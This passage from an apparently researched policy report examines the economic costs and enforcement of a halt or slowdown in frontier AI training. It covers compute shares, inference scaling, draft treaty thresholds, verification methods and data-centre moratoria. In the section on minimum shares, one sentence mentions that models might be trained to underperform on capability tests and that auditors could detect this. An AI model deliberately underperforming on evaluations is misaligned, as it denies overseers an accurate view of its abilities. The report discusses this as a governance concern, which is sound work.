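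Because doctors and teachers are scarce in poor countries, these countries could lose more than rich ones if better models would have provided medical care and teaching cheaply. They would also gain more from cheap access to existing models, so their loss would depend on whether companies used the computing capacity freed by halting training to serve them.

The effect on workers would depend partly on whether existing models can already do their work. A halt would do little to protect an animator whose clients already find Fable 5.2 good enough. An architect whose projects are still just beyond the model would get two more years to earn and retrain, while the architect's clients would keep paying for a professional. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* cites work by Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh in which wages rise, stagnate or collapse during a transition to AI that can do most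 human work. A delay would hurt most workers if wages were going to rise, but temporarily protect them if wages were going to collapse.

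## Can a rule stop training and leave commercial inference alone?

The costs and benefits described so far assume that officials can stop capability research while customers keep using existing models. A rule could stop the largest training runs fairly reliably, because they need so many linked chips. Other capability research is harder to separate from commercial use, because much of it consists of running models. Answering a customer's question takes nearly the same calculations as producing training data for the next model.

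### Where running a model turns into training

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts the same graded tasks many times, and the developer adjusts its parameters to make successful attempts more likely. The attempts are ordinary inference, which doesn't change the model, and they can use a great deal of compute. Toby Ord's *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* (2025) cites reports that xAI used roughly as much compute for reinforcement learning as for pre-training when it built Grok 4, and that OpenAI may have used its o1 model to generate training data for o3.

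Ord's example of how far this can go is AlphaGo Zero, Google DeepMind's program for playing the board game Go. The program played against itself, using extra compute on each move to search through possible continuations. DeepMind then trained it to pick similar moves without the search, and repeated the cycle after every 25,000 games. After 40 days and 29 million games, its rating was 5,185 with search and 3,055 without, while the best human players were in the low 3,000s. Ord says the method may not work as well for language models, and he knew of no laboratory that had managed it by October 2025.

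A rule that banned only changes to a model's parameters would leave developers free to prepare training data throughout a halt. A rule that allowed inference only for outside customers would stop developers from doing this themselves, but another company could generate the data as a customer and sell it back. To prevent this, AI Futures Project proposes that developers agree not to buy AI-generated data from anyone, and not to train on customers' data or any other data they retain from serving them.

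These bans restrict what developers do with a model's answers, so officials would not have to restrict customers' requests. During a full halt, the bans would do developers little harm, because developers could not train new frontier models anyway. If the bans ended with the halt, developers could resume training with two years of stored conversations, and those with the most customers would gain the most. If the bans covered that data permanently, developers would lose a record of where their products fail, which they could otherwise use once training resumed.

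Developers' use of their own models raises a further problem, because a halt would forbid only some of it. An Anthropic engineer might ask Claude to repair the billing system and then to speed up training code, and only the second request would break the rule. The AI Futures Project thinks auditors could learn to tell AI research from other work by looking at what a model is doing, though it expects them to need some practice.

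European law already draws a line of this kind. According to PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines*, developers estimating a model's training compute under EU guidelines must include synthetic data generation and fine-tuning as well as pre-training. The guidelines (European Commission, 2025) describe how to estimate the total from either the hardware or the model's architecture. But the EU uses the total to decide which duties a developer has, so a miscount might mean extra paperwork or a missed safety review. Under a halt, a miscount could block a lawful product or allow a forbidden training run.

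### Better answers without training

Even a rule that perfectly separated training from inference would not keep capabilities constant, because longer reasoning during inference can replace some training. Ord cites an estimate that ten times as much inference on a task can improve performance as much as three to ten times as much pre-training. In his example, a model trained with 10^24 floating-point arithmetic operations (FLOP) uses 10,000 times more inference to perform like one trained with 10^27.

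Ord's example fits the estimate. A 10,000-fold increase is four tenfold steps. If each step is worth three to ten times as much training, all four are worth 81 to 10,000 times as much, and Ord assumes 1,000. His example is probably near the limit, though, since he notes that the gains often level off after a few tenfold steps. Going further takes substantial research, which a halt could forbid. Longer reasoning also helps most in fields such as mathematics and programming, where someone can check the answer.

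Ord concludes that rules based on training compute will become less reliable. The EU's AI Act places extra duties on models trained with at least 10^25 FLOP, and California's AI safety law uses 10^26. A model below either threshold could perform like one above it if a customer paid for enough inference. Ord would still keep such thresholds, because the most capable models will probably remain those with the most training, and those models also benefit from longer reasoning. Regulators could add a lower threshold for models trained to reason at length, though that would complicate the rule. They could also test models with a large inference budget.

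For a training halt, the average effect would be small. If a developer moved all its research chips to serving customers, inference would rise by a factor of 2.11 under the split assumed earlier. If customers used all the extra inference for longer reasoning on the same tasks, the effect would be equivalent to multiplying training compute by 1.4 to 2.1, by Ord's figures. Training compute for language models grew about fivefold a year from 2020 to 2024, so the gain would equal roughly three to six months of growth at that pace.

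A few users could gain much more by concentrating inference on one problem. A task that normally costs $1 would cost $10,000 with 10,000 times the usual inference. Few businesses would pay that routinely, but a laboratory might pay it for an important proof, and a criminal group might pay it for help with a weapon. Limiting inference on every task would protect against the criminal use, but it would remove one of the easiest ways for customers to use the released compute. Limiting only the very largest requests would do much less economic harm.

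### Allowed, halted and disputed work

The table sorts the main activities by how a training halt would probably treat them.

| Activity | Status | Economic cost of banning it | Safety cost of allowing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serving customers with existing models | Allowed | Developers lose almost all their revenue | Present misuse continues |
| Security fixes to software and data centres | Allowed | Customers' data is at risk | Almost none |
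| Scientific computing without AI, such as weather simulation | Allowed | Worse forecasts and slower engineering | Almost none, if inspectors can recognise it |
| New frontier runs, and the experiments and data behind them | Halted | Better models arrive later | The danger the halt is meant to prevent |
| Retraining a model to close a security hole | Disputed | Customers keep a flawed model or lose it | The repair may also make the model more capable |
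| Fine-tuning for one customer or trade | Disputed | Models fit particular jobs less well | Narrow improvements may add up to general ones |
| Small new models | Disputed | Start-ups and universities lose products and research | Small experiments yield methods for larger models |
| Safety research | Disputed | Little lost revenue, but slower progress towards a safe restart | Much of it also improves capabilities |
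| Training AI for science | Disputed | Slower work on drugs and materials | Some methods carry over to general models |
| Much longer reasoning on one task | Disputed | Less demand for released compute | Some users get the abilities of a stronger model |
| Developers' everyday use of their own models | Disputed | Slower work on billing, support and products | AI research may continue under another name |
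| Research into cheaper inference | Disputed | Prices stop falling as fast | The same chips can do more AI work, including research |

Small models are a difficult case because small experiments matter so much. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites a finding that researchers developed about half of the new methods in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 with less computing power than eight H100 chips provide. Banning experiments of that size would affect almost every university that teaches AI. But many ideas that work in small models fail in large ones, so researchers need bigger experiments to identify the useful ones. A rule that allowed small models but forbade the bigger experiments would keep most of the economic value, though it would let some progress continue.

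For safety research, AI Futures Project would require companies to publish their work instead of judging its purpose. Companies would publish the results and most of the code from research run on a set share of their compute. A company that used this share to improve capabilities would pay the whole cost and give the benefit to its competitors. However, companies might keep their best production code out of experiments they had to publish, which would make the research less relevant to the models people use. AI Futures Project would therefore start with a small share, such as 5%, and allow exceptions that auditors approve.

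Scientific work needs a clear exemption, or laboratories will avoid projects that might be illegal. A list of approved fields, such as protein structure or climate modelling, would reduce the 15% slowdown in other high-performance computing that McCluskey assumed. The list would also give developers a reason to describe general research as medical, so someone would still have to check what each project trained.

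### The thresholds of the 2025 draft agreement

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) gives numerical values for many of these lines. The draft treaty, written at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, would have the United States and China lead a coalition that limits training and research but lets people keep using existing models. The last two columns below convert the limits into time and money, assuming 16 H100 chips are used efficiently and rented at October's price of $2.74 an hour each.

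| Training run | Rule in the draft | Time on 16 H100s | Chip rent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 10^22 FLOP | Free of oversight | Up to 7 days | Up to $8,000 |
| 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP | Inspectors must approve it and may monitor it | 7 days to 2 years | $8,000 to $770,000 |
| Above 10^24 FLOP | Banned | More than 2 years | More than $770,000 |
| Further training of an existing model above 10^23 FLOP | Banned | More than 73 days | More than $77,000 |

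Ordinary fine-tuning would fall well within these limits. By a common rule of thumb, training takes six FLOP per parameter for each token. Fine-tuning a model of 100 billion parameters on 100 million tokens of a hospital's records would take 6 × 10^19 FLOP, less than 1% of the amount that requires approval.

The limit on new models is much stricter. DeepSeek-V3, an open-weight model from 2024, took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP to train, so the draft would ban new training runs as large as those behind models already on sale. Small developers could not catch up with the leaders by training large models. This would protect the leaders from new rivals, but not from open-weight models already in circulation. The coalition's technical body could exempt safety evaluations, self-driving vehicles, medical technology and other work it judged safe.

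Any group of chips with more capacity than 16 H100s (about $500,000 worth in 2025) would have to be in a declared and monitored facility within 120 days. A single rack of the kind used to serve large models exceeds that limit, so inspectors would visit almost every company that runs frontier models for customers. Owners would keep their chips, and large data centres could stay where they are. Some owners of small clusters might have to move their chips to a larger site and use them remotely.

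Scher and colleagues would also restrict research, citing a trend in which the compute needed to reach a given capability falls threefold each year. At that rate, a developer would need only a ninth as much after two years. The restricted research includes work on more efficient AI chips and better ways to make them, and the coalition could also cap chip production. Newer chips have been a major source of cheaper inference, so customers would notice these limits. The draft therefore goes well beyond a training halt and would hurt chipmakers more than a halt alone.

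The draft leaves most inference alone because Scher and colleagues judged in August 2025 that running existing models did not obviously do much to advance superintelligence. They concede that once a model is dangerous to run, governments must control inference as well as training, which "would require more invasive measures". Their judgment is harder to defend now that Claude writes most of Anthropic's code and greatly speeds up the company's training experiments. If governments decided that customers could use such models to do forbidden research, inspectors might need software that screens customers' requests and the models' answers. Hospitals, banks and law firms would have reason to object to this screening, and some might stop using outside models.

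### Checks that exist today

A government enforcing a halt on its own companies could begin by requiring each developer to declare how it divides its compute among customers, safety research and other work. Scher suggests that at least five employees from different divisions sign a statement that no forbidden research is taking place. One model is American company law, which requires chief executives to certify financial reports personally and imposes criminal penalties for false statements. But Fist and colleagues find that US law requires almost no disclosure of how developers use compute, so Congress or the states would have to create that requirement.

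Auditors inside the companies could check the declarations. The US nuclear regulator has kept full-time inspectors at every American nuclear power plant since 1978. AI Futures Project wants auditors at AI companies to have the same access as a privileged employee, so they can confirm that inference sold to outsiders really goes to outsiders. Outside reviewers get much less access today. *Total research transparency would be nice*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes a review in which METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, sent developers a questionnaire. Company lawyers and communications staff reviewed the answers, and the companies could redact whatever they shared.

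Cloud companies hold a second set of records, which show how many chips OpenAI and Anthropic each rent and where those chips are. A regulator could compare these records with the developer's declaration, although they would not show the purpose of every job. Google would be harder to check this way because it supplies its own chips. Cloud companies already offer tools that detect unauthorised cryptocurrency mining, according to Scher, and similar tools could flag some kinds of training.

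Whistleblowers may be the cheapest way to check compliance. Scher estimates that tens of thousands of people at most have the skills to advance frontier research, and many would know if their employer broke the rules. The US securities regulator pays whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the penalties it collects and has paid more than $2 billion since 2010. California already protects AI employees who report catastrophic dangers. AI Futures Project thinks interviews and whistleblower protection might be enough to enforce a domestic rule if the penalties were harsh.

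Fist and colleagues agree that a government might enforce domestic limits today without new technology. A publicly listed company with thousands of employees and a few large suppliers has a lot to lose from breaking the law. Rival governments have less reason to trust one another's auditors and would want evidence that does not depend on the honesty of the other side's companies.

### Checks still in development

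Governments could ask for hardware that runs models but cannot train large ones. Since one copy of a finished model needs only a few dozen linked chips, inspectors could leave fast links within each small group of chips and allow only slow links between groups. Customers would lose little speed. The restriction would work best against large pre-training runs and do less to limit data generation, so the rules on AI-generated data would still matter.

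Engineers could also build limits into the chips themselves. In *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) propose capping a chip's calculations and requiring a licence for it to keep working, but they acknowledge that the hardware changes in particular are not ready to use. Scher and colleagues expect secure versions to take two to five years, but think that adding such controls to existing chips might take one or two years if governments already knew where the chips were.

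Another approach is to monitor a data centre's network connections. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a device that records the traffic for later checking, in a way that both the owner and the inspectors can trust. The device is only a schematic design so far. A simpler approach is to meter power, since training tends to draw more power than inference and in more synchronised peaks. Nobody yet knows how well this would work if an owner tried to mislead the inspectors.

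Experts disagree about how ready the verification technology is. The UN's *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) lists the division of compute between training and inference among what inspectors can verify today or in the near future. Fist and colleagues say that none of the technologies is mature and count barely 50 people working on them worldwide. Both views can be right if the first assumes that the owner of the compute cooperates and the second assumes that the owner resists. A treaty between rivals has to work even when the owner resists.

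*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for international agreements. Seven include on-site inspectors, but only two include identity checks on cloud customers. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that governments could control declared sites even if the limits became much stricter, but that undeclared sites would become much harder to find as the amount of compute needed for dangerous work fell. The commercial data centres at issue here are mostly easier to control, because they are large and have known owners.

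Koopmanschap and Barten are confident about declared sites partly because inspectors could always cut the power. The draft agreement also requires owners to switch off chips whose use inspectors cannot verify. Such shutdowns are the most important economic consequence of weak verification. AI Futures Project warns that countries that made a deal without preparation might temporarily have to shut down the large majority of their AI chips. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* says data-centre monitoring would take one to two years to get ready, but in the reference case the world has little notice.

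A partial shutdown need not interrupt service at first. A developer that uses 45% of its compute for customers could switch off the other 55% and serve them as before, though it would have no released compute to sell. If it had to switch off 80%, it could supply only 44% of its present inference. By the earlier pricing formula, at an elasticity of 0.8, the price would have to rise to about 2.8 times its present level to cut demand to match. Customers would face a severe shortage, even though the halt was supposed to make inference cheaper.

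## Which kinds of restriction would cost the economy least?

The cost of restricting AI development depends heavily on how the rules affect the use of compute that developers now devote to capability research. Some rules would leave it in research, while others would shift it to serving customers or to safety work. A ban on new data centres would make inference scarce without redirecting any of this compute. A government choosing between these rules would also need to know how much each would slow research, how hard it would be to administer and how it might fail.

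### A cap on the largest training runs

A training compute cap bans any run that uses more than a set amount of computation. Al Ramiah and colleagues favour caps because officials can count the calculations before a run begins, whereas tests of a finished model find only the dangers that testers know to look for. They note that proposals often start from a figure such as 10^25 FLOP. At October's chip rental prices, a run of that size costs about $8 million if the chips work efficiently. The $25 billion that OpenAI is likely to spend on research compute in 2026 would pay for more than 3,000 such runs.

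A cap on the size of training runs would be one of the least costly restrictions, mostly because it would restrict so little. A developer would move chips from its largest runs to smaller ones, so customers would get no extra inference. Prices, revenue and chip orders would hardly change at first, and the small models available to customers would keep improving.

A fixed cap also weakens with time. If the compute needed to reach a given capability keeps falling threefold a year, as the drafters of the 2025 agreement assumed, officials would have to lower a cap of 10^25 FLOP to about 10^24 FLOP within two years to keep it equally strict. Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest that officials adjust the cap when a model reaches a given score on broad tests with less compute than earlier models needed. Companies would then have to plan training runs that a later decision might forbid.

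### Minimum shares for customers and safety research

AI Futures Project proposes four ways to slow American developers, two of which set minimum shares of compute for particular uses. One requires developers to use all their compute for inference, which amounts to a halt in training. A government could impose this rule with almost no preparation, so the group would use it as a stopgap until better rules were ready, such as one requiring at least 70% of compute for external inference and 25% for published safety research.

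Gan describes another kind of pause, in which developers move all their compute for capability research to safety research and customers keep their present share. The table starts from the earlier split for a frontier developer and applies the earlier pricing formula. It assumes developers sell all the inference a rule sets aside for customers.

| Rule | Capability research | Safety research | Customers | Price, elasticity 0.8 | Revenue, elasticity 0.8 | Revenue, elasticity 1.2 |
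|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No restriction | 50% | 5% | 45% | No change | No change | No change |
| 100% inference floor | 0% | 0% | 100% | −63% | −18% | +14% |
| Halt that allows present safety research | 0% | 5% | 95% | −61% | −17% | +13% |
| Mix of 70% customers, 25% safety | 5% | 25% | 70% | −42% | −10% | +8% |
| Pause with released compute in safety research | 0% | 55% | 45% | No change | No change | No change |

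Safety research uses compute that would otherwise push prices down, and it shortens the gap in chip orders. If customers' demand grew by a factor of 1.6 a year at constant prices, it would fill the 70% share in 11 months, compared with 19 months for 95%.

However, safety research brings in no revenue, so requiring a minimum share for it makes growth more expensive. Under the mix, a developer must add $25 of compute for safety research for every $70 it adds for customers, which raises the compute cost of serving new customers by 36%. At Anthropic, the cost would rise from at most 15 cents per dollar of revenue to about 20. At OpenAI, on its 2025 figures, it would rise from 34 cents to 46. Both could probably afford this, since they would spend far less on capability research. A permanent 55% share for safety would be much harder to afford, because each $45 for customers would require another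 $55. A government could avoid this problem by requiring a fixed amount of safety compute instead of a share.

Safety research also gains less from each additional unit of compute. In Gan's model, half of what safety researchers learn needs no dedicated compute, and the rest grows with the square root of the compute they use. Raising the safety share from 5% to 25% would speed up learning by a factor of 1.6, and raising it from 5% to 55% would speed it up by a factor of only 2.2. These returns are assumptions, but they suggest that part of the released compute would be more useful for serving customers.

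The mix slows capability research less than its 5% share of compute suggests. Gan assumes that the pace of this research also grows with the square root of compute, so cutting its share from 50% to 5% would reduce the pace to about 32% of what it would otherwise be. AI Futures Project expects some safety research to improve capabilities too, by as much as spending another 5% of compute on capability research would, which would bring the pace to about 45%.

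A constant share also allows more research as developers add chips. If compute doubles every six months, as in Gan's scenario, 5% of a developer's compute in 20 months will equal the 50% it uses for capability research today. AI Futures Project would therefore have officials measure the capabilities of companies' internal models and adjust the minimum shares as needed. Companies might train their models to do badly on these tests, but the group expects auditors to detect this by training the models further on research tasks to reveal hidden ability.

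### Who should give up compute for safety?

Any increase in safety research takes compute from customers or from capability research. Gan's allocation model compares these two sources for a single developer that keeps advancing. Over 18 months, the developer's AI models progress from fully automating coding to outperforming top experts at virtually all mental work. The chance of catastrophe grows with each month the developer uses a capable model and with each step to a stronger one. Safety research builds knowledge that reduces all later danger.

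In the model, a regulator tries to make a catastrophe as unlikely as possible within two limits. No advance may arrive more than 12 months late, and customers may lose only a set amount of service. In the main case, the limit on lost service is 11.5% of what customers would otherwise receive during the 18 months, or about two months of average service.

The value of service grows with the square root of customers' compute. If the extra compute for safety research comes only from customers, at a constant rate, an 11.5% loss in the value of service corresponds to cutting their share of the developer's compute from 45% to 35.2% (45% × 0.885²). Safety research then gets almost 15%, capability research keeps 50%, and no model is delayed.

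If capability research provides the compute instead, customers keep their share but wait longer for better models. They also wait longer for the end of the 18-month development period, when the developer no longer needs its research chips. If customers could use all of those chips, their share would jump to 95% at that point, so they would lose a lot with each month of this second delay. They would lose little from it if they could use no more than a 45% share.

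The value of service at the end rises by √(final share ÷ 35.2%) − 1, which is 64% if customers' final share is 95% and 13% if it is 45%. Gan calculates that capability research is the cheaper source of compute when this rise is below 34.3%, so the break-even final share is 35.2% × 1.343², or 63.5%. Customers should give up the compute if their final share is above that threshold, and capability research should give up some too if it is below.

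The threshold depends on a trade-off between danger and service. Taking compute from research reduces danger 25% more than taking the same amount from customers, because safety knowledge has longer to build up before each advance, but it also delays service. Taking compute from customers removes 0.084 units of danger for each unit of service lost. Taking it from research removes 0.062 units if customers could use all the freed chips at the end, and 0.111 if they could use none of them.

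Under the constant rule that takes compute from customers, the modelled chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 58%. It falls to 51% if the developer does most of the extra safety research early, starting with more than a third of its compute and returning to 5% halfway through the rise in capability. Customers lose less this way because the developer has fewer chips and weaker models at the start. For the same limit on lost service, cutting capability research as well would lower the risk by less than one further percentage point. If customers could lose three times as much service, that cut would lower the risk by 2 to 8 points, depending on how many of the freed chips customers could use.

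These percentages follow from Gan's judgments about the starting risk (75%), how danger grows, and how well safety research works. If the starting risk were 25%, the same approach would reduce it to 14%. In the main case, Gan also assumes that the danger ends with the 18 months. If it continued afterwards, one version of the rule would leave the chance of catastrophe above 99%.

The 63.5% threshold is just as sensitive. It ranges from about 43% to 240% depending on how quickly extra inference loses its value to customers, and a threshold above 95% means that research should give up compute regardless of how much customers could use. The same is true if research takes more than 64% of a developer's compute, as it may at Anthropic. The 51% result also leaves capability research at half of all compute, so it describes neither a halt nor the 70% and 25% mix. The model is most useful for its reasoning,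 which is that customers lose more from delay if they can readily use research chips, and that they lose less by giving up compute for safety at the start than later.

### A limit on the models that researchers use

The third option from AI Futures Project puts no limit on compute. Developers could keep training and selling their newest models, but for AI research they could use only models that finished training at least nine months earlier. The public would therefore get new models before the developer's own researchers could use them. At the pace Anthropic reported in June, a nine-month-old model can reliably complete tasks about a fifth as long as the newest model can.

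This rule would probably cost customers very little. Developers would still have reason to buy chips, and better models would still arrive. Research would slow only to the extent that it depended on recent models, so people who doubt that AI can greatly speed up AI research would have little reason to object. In the group's modelling, research under this rule moves faster than under minimum compute shares at low capability levels, and slower at high ones, where the danger is greater.

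This rule would not amount to a halt, however, because human researchers would keep working and the models they were allowed to use would keep improving, nine months behind the frontier. Auditors would have to recognise AI research among a model's other tasks. The rule would also have to cover outside researchers, or a developer could hire a contractor to do its research with the newest model. Exempting safety research would create another loophole, but without an exemption safety researchers would have to use older models. One remedy would be to exempt only safety research whose results are published.

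### A ceiling on assessed risk

The fourth option limits danger directly. Several outside organisations would study each developer, with the same access to its systems as an employee, and estimate the existential risk from its work over a coming period. The government would average their estimates and require the developer to keep that average below a ceiling. AI Futures Project gives 1% a month as an example, based on three companies and a total risk of around 40%. Three companies each running a 1% monthly risk would reach that total in about 17 months. For comparison, the US aviation regulator allows a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight-hour.

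A risk ceiling is economically attractive because each developer could meet it in the cheapest way it found. It could slow down, monitor its models more closely, withdraw a dangerous one or use training methods that were safer but ten times less efficient. A developer with good evidence of safety could keep training at full speed. In Gan's version, a developer that reaches the ceiling slows down just enough to stay there and moves the freed compute to safety research, so customers would not see a large increase in cheap inference.

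But nobody has a reliable way to measure this kind of risk. Developers would press the assessors for low estimates, and a government could use high ones to punish a company it disliked. The group points out that compute shares are harder to abuse because they apply equally to everyone. A monthly ceiling might also lead developers to favor quick fixes over long-term safety research. Investors would struggle to plan, since a change in one estimate from 0.9% to 1.1% could stop a project worth billions.

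### Acting only when a danger threshold is crossed

Under Fist and colleagues' conditional plan, officials would first specify which kinds of automated research are likely to cause severe harm. Once a company crosses a threshold, the government would encourage it to move staff and compute to inference and new applications, or to research that makes AI safer or society better able to withstand attacks.

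The plan would cost almost nothing if the dangers never appeared. That is one of five tests that Fist and colleagues set for any near-term policy, which should also target only serious and irreversible harms, slow the spread of existing AI as little as possible, avoid disadvantaging cautious companies and countries, and create no powers that someone is likely to misuse. Preparing would also be cheap. They propose giving the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the US government's AI testing body, at least $84 million a year, which is less than Anthropic spends on compute in a day.

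However, the plan does not yet set the thresholds or the size of the incentives. A developer that expected a decisive lead from automated research might turn down any subsidy the government could afford. If half of Anthropic's compute goes to capability research, a 20% subsidy to redirect that compute would cost about $1 billion a quarter for that company alone. The government might also act too late. In the most worrying scenario Fist and colleagues consider, large jumps in capability come every week or every day.

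### Taxes and tradable permits

A tax on capability research would make it more expensive without banning it. At October's rent of $2.74 an hour for an H100, a 50% tax would raise the cost of research to $4.11 an hour and leave the cost of inference unchanged. Developers would drop their least promising experiments first. The government could spend the revenue on safety, but it could not know in advance how much research would stop, and a company that expected to win the race might pay the tax and continue.

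Tradable permits would fix the total amount of research and let companies decide who does it. Suppose two developers each use 100 units of compute for research, and a government wants to halve the total. Each unit given up costs one company $5 million and the other $2 million. If both must cut 50 units, the total cost is $350 million. If they can trade permits, the second company sells its 50 permits to the first and stops its research, and the total cost falls to $200 million.

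That saving comes with a danger, because one company, perhaps the least cautious, now does all the research. Gan cites work by Guerreiro and colleagues showing that taxes are not enough when developers disagree about the risk. One likely reason is that the developer least worried about a catastrophe sees the most value in continuing and will pay the most to do so.

Tradable permits and taxes both suit a slowdown better than a halt. In a halt the government would issue no permits, so companies would have nothing to trade, and a tax high enough to stop all research would work as a ban. Officials would also have to separate research from inference, as they would under a minimum share. A tax on all AI chips would avoid that task but make inference more expensive too. According to Gan, the economist Charles Jones has asked whether such a tax should fund safety research.

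### Bans on new data centres

A building ban leaves training at existing sites legal, so it can restrict the growth of inference while research continues. The next table shows the possible effect on a developer with 100 units of compute today, assuming that its compute would otherwise grow by a factor of 2.6 a year, as the world's did over the past year.

| After two years | Capability research | Safety research | Customers |
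|---|---|---|---|
| No restriction | 338 | 34 | 304 |
| Mix of 70% customers, 25% safety | 34 | 169 | 473 |
| Complete building ban, present split | 50 | 5 | 45 |

By the square-root rule, capability research after two years would run at 32% of its unrestricted pace under the mix and 38% under the ban. The two would therefore slow research about equally by then, but customers would have ten times as much compute under the mix. In its first months, the ban would barely slow research. This comparison makes the mix look somewhat better than it is, because developers would order fewer chips once research needed less compute.

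Scarcity would push prices up. If demand doubled and the developer kept half its chips for research, the price of inference would have to rise to about 2.4 times its present level, assuming a price elasticity of demand of 0.8. Owners of existing chips would gain at their customers' expense. Higher prices would also give the developer a reason to move chips from research to serving customers, and moving all of them would meet the doubled demand at about today's price. But a developer afraid of falling behind might keep training instead.

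The broadest American proposal is Senator Bernie Sanders' *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act*. Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduced the House version in June with nine co-sponsors (Office of Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, *Ocasio-Cortez Introduces House Version of the AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, 2026). The sponsors want to slow AI development "to give democracy a chance to catch up" (Office of Bernie Sanders, *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, 2026).

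The bill would stop construction and upgrades, even at sites where work had already begun. It would cover any site used to develop or run AI models at scale, as well as sites above 20 megawatts with high-powered or liquid-cooled racks. Because the US Senate text counts server racks as part of a data centre, the ban on upgrades might also keep owners from replacing old chips. The moratorium would last until Congress passed laws on product safety, workers' share of AI's gains, electricity bills and the environment, and expressly ended it.

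The bill would also block exports of AI hardware to countries without comparable laws. Chipmakers could therefore lose most of their American orders and many foreign ones, while OpenAI could still start a larger training run on chips it already had. WRTV's *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez push bill to impose AI data center moratorium* (2026) called the bill unlikely to advance in either chamber, but it was published in March, before Democrats won both.

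State bans are milder. In July New York became the first state to pause large data centres. Its order holds up state environmental permits for sites able to use 50 megawatts or more until the state finishes an environmental study. The governor expects the study to take about a year, though Foley & Lardner's *New York Just Pressed Pause on Large Data Center Permitting* (2026) notes that the order sets no deadline. The order also covers expansions but exempts sites used mainly for manufacturing, medical care, education or research, according to MeriTalk SLG's *New York Pauses New Hyperscale Data Centers for Up to One Year*. Fully permitted projects can go ahead, Quartz (2026) reports.

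New York's pause has probably cost the industry little so far, since the state had not attracted the biggest data centres, according to ABC News' *New York to impose the country's first statewide moratorium on data centers* (2026). Maine's governor vetoed a similar measure because it would have blocked a project in a town that had lost its mill. Data Center Watch's *New York's Moratorium Marks a New Phase in Data Center Politics* (2026) counted 14 state legislatures with bills to restrict data centres, but found that towns and cities had enacted most of the limits.

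Thomas (2026), in *Newly Elected Governors Could Pause 41% of America’s Planned Data Centers*, counts nine states where, after November's elections, the governor or governor-elect has promised or imposed a pause. These states hold 158.6 gigawatts of planned capacity, or 41% of the US total, and Stock and Thornton (2026), in *Some 40% of US Planned Data Center Capacity Is in States Wanting*, report a similar share. More than half of that capacity, 88.4 gigawatts, is in Texas. Its governor-elect, Gina Hinojosa, pledged an "immediate moratorium" until the legislature protects Texans, according to Bickerton (2026), in *Texas hits brakes on data centers — and Elon Musk’s plans*.

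Thomas expects pauses rather than permanent bans, and thinks they pose less risk to the 56.7 gigawatts already under construction nationwide. Republicans still control the Texas Senate, so new rules there will require a deal. Companies could also build in other states or abroad, which would limit the cost to the industry and the effect on AI research.

Building bans do have some advantages. Inspectors can recognise a construction site much more easily than they can tell research from inference. A ban would also leave developers with less spare compute to put into research when restrictions ended. AI Futures Project sees that spare compute as a danger of long international agreements.

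### The designs in the reference case

Some form of inference floor is the most practical of these designs for a two-year worldwide halt at short notice, because officials have not yet prepared thresholds or risk assessments. It would cost less if governments let developers divide the released compute between customers and safety research, with a modest minimum for safety. If governments only wanted to slow AI that builds AI, the nine-month limit would probably cost customers least. A building ban would cost customers the most relative to the restraint it achieved.

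In the table, "measured" judgments are based on accounts, counts or observed events, or on estimates made from them. "Modelled" judgments come from calculations with assumed inputs, and "argued" judgments are based on reasoning alone.

| Design | Released compute | Revenue and chip orders | Restraint over two years | Administration | Main way it could fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute cap | Stays in research (argued) | Little change (argued) | Weak, since final runs took only 7% of OpenAI's compute spending in 2024 (measured) | Fairly easy for large runs (argued) | Better methods make the cap outdated (measured) |
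| 100% inference floor | Goes to customers or stands idle (argued) | Revenue falls 18% or rises 14%; chip orders fall (modelled) | Strong (argued) | Simple rule, but auditors must check who the customers are (argued) | Prices collapse (modelled) |
| Mix of 70% customers, 25% safety | Goes to customers and safety research (argued) | Revenue falls 10% or rises 8%; shorter gap in orders (modelled) | Research at 32% to 45% of its normal pace (modelled) | Auditors must check two shares (argued) | Safety work improves capabilities (argued) |
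| Nine-month limit on research models | None (argued) | Little change (argued) | Grows as AI does more of the research (modelled) | Auditors must recognise AI research (argued) | Researchers disguise their use of new models (argued) |
| Ceiling on assessed risk | Each developer decides (argued) | Hard to predict (argued) | Depends on the assessors (argued) | Very hard at short notice (argued) | Companies or officials sway the estimates (argued) |
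| Conditional plan | None until a threshold, then customers and safety (argued) | Little change until a threshold (argued) | None until a threshold (argued) | Officials must first set thresholds (argued) | Government acts too late (argued) |
| Tax or permits on research | Least valuable research gives up compute first (argued) | Developers' costs rise (argued) | Uncertain with a tax, fixed with permits (argued) | Needs the same checks as a floor (argued) | The least cautious company does most research (argued) |
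| Ban on new data centres | None (argued) | Inference prices rise and chip orders collapse (modelled) | Weak at first; research at 38% of its normal pace after two years (modelled) | Fairly easy, as New York's permit pause shows (measured) | Training continues at existing sites (argued) |

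## How could a halt be introduced, cushioned and ended?

The cost of each of these designs also depends on whether the government warns companies in advance, whether it shares out the losses, and when and how fast it lets training resume.

### Notice, triggers and gradual tightening

A halt ordered without warning would hurt suppliers most. On the earlier worldwide estimates, if buyers had to take a year of chip deliveries they couldn't cancel, the resulting surplus would lengthen the gap in new orders by one to two years. With 12 to 18 months' notice, about as far ahead as Anthropic arranges its compute, buyers could avoid much of that surplus.

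Notice would also give developers time for a last rush of training. Suppose a developer with a year's notice raised capability research from 50% to 80% of its compute. Research would run about 26% faster by Gan's square-root rule, giving the developer roughly three extra months of progress. But it would have to cut its customers' share of compute from 45% to 15%, so most developers would probably rush less. The year of ordinary research matters more than the rush, because at the pace Anthropic reported in June, the length of task a model can reliably complete would grow eightfold. A government could limit the rush by freezing each developer's research compute on the day it gave notice, but it would need auditors from that day.

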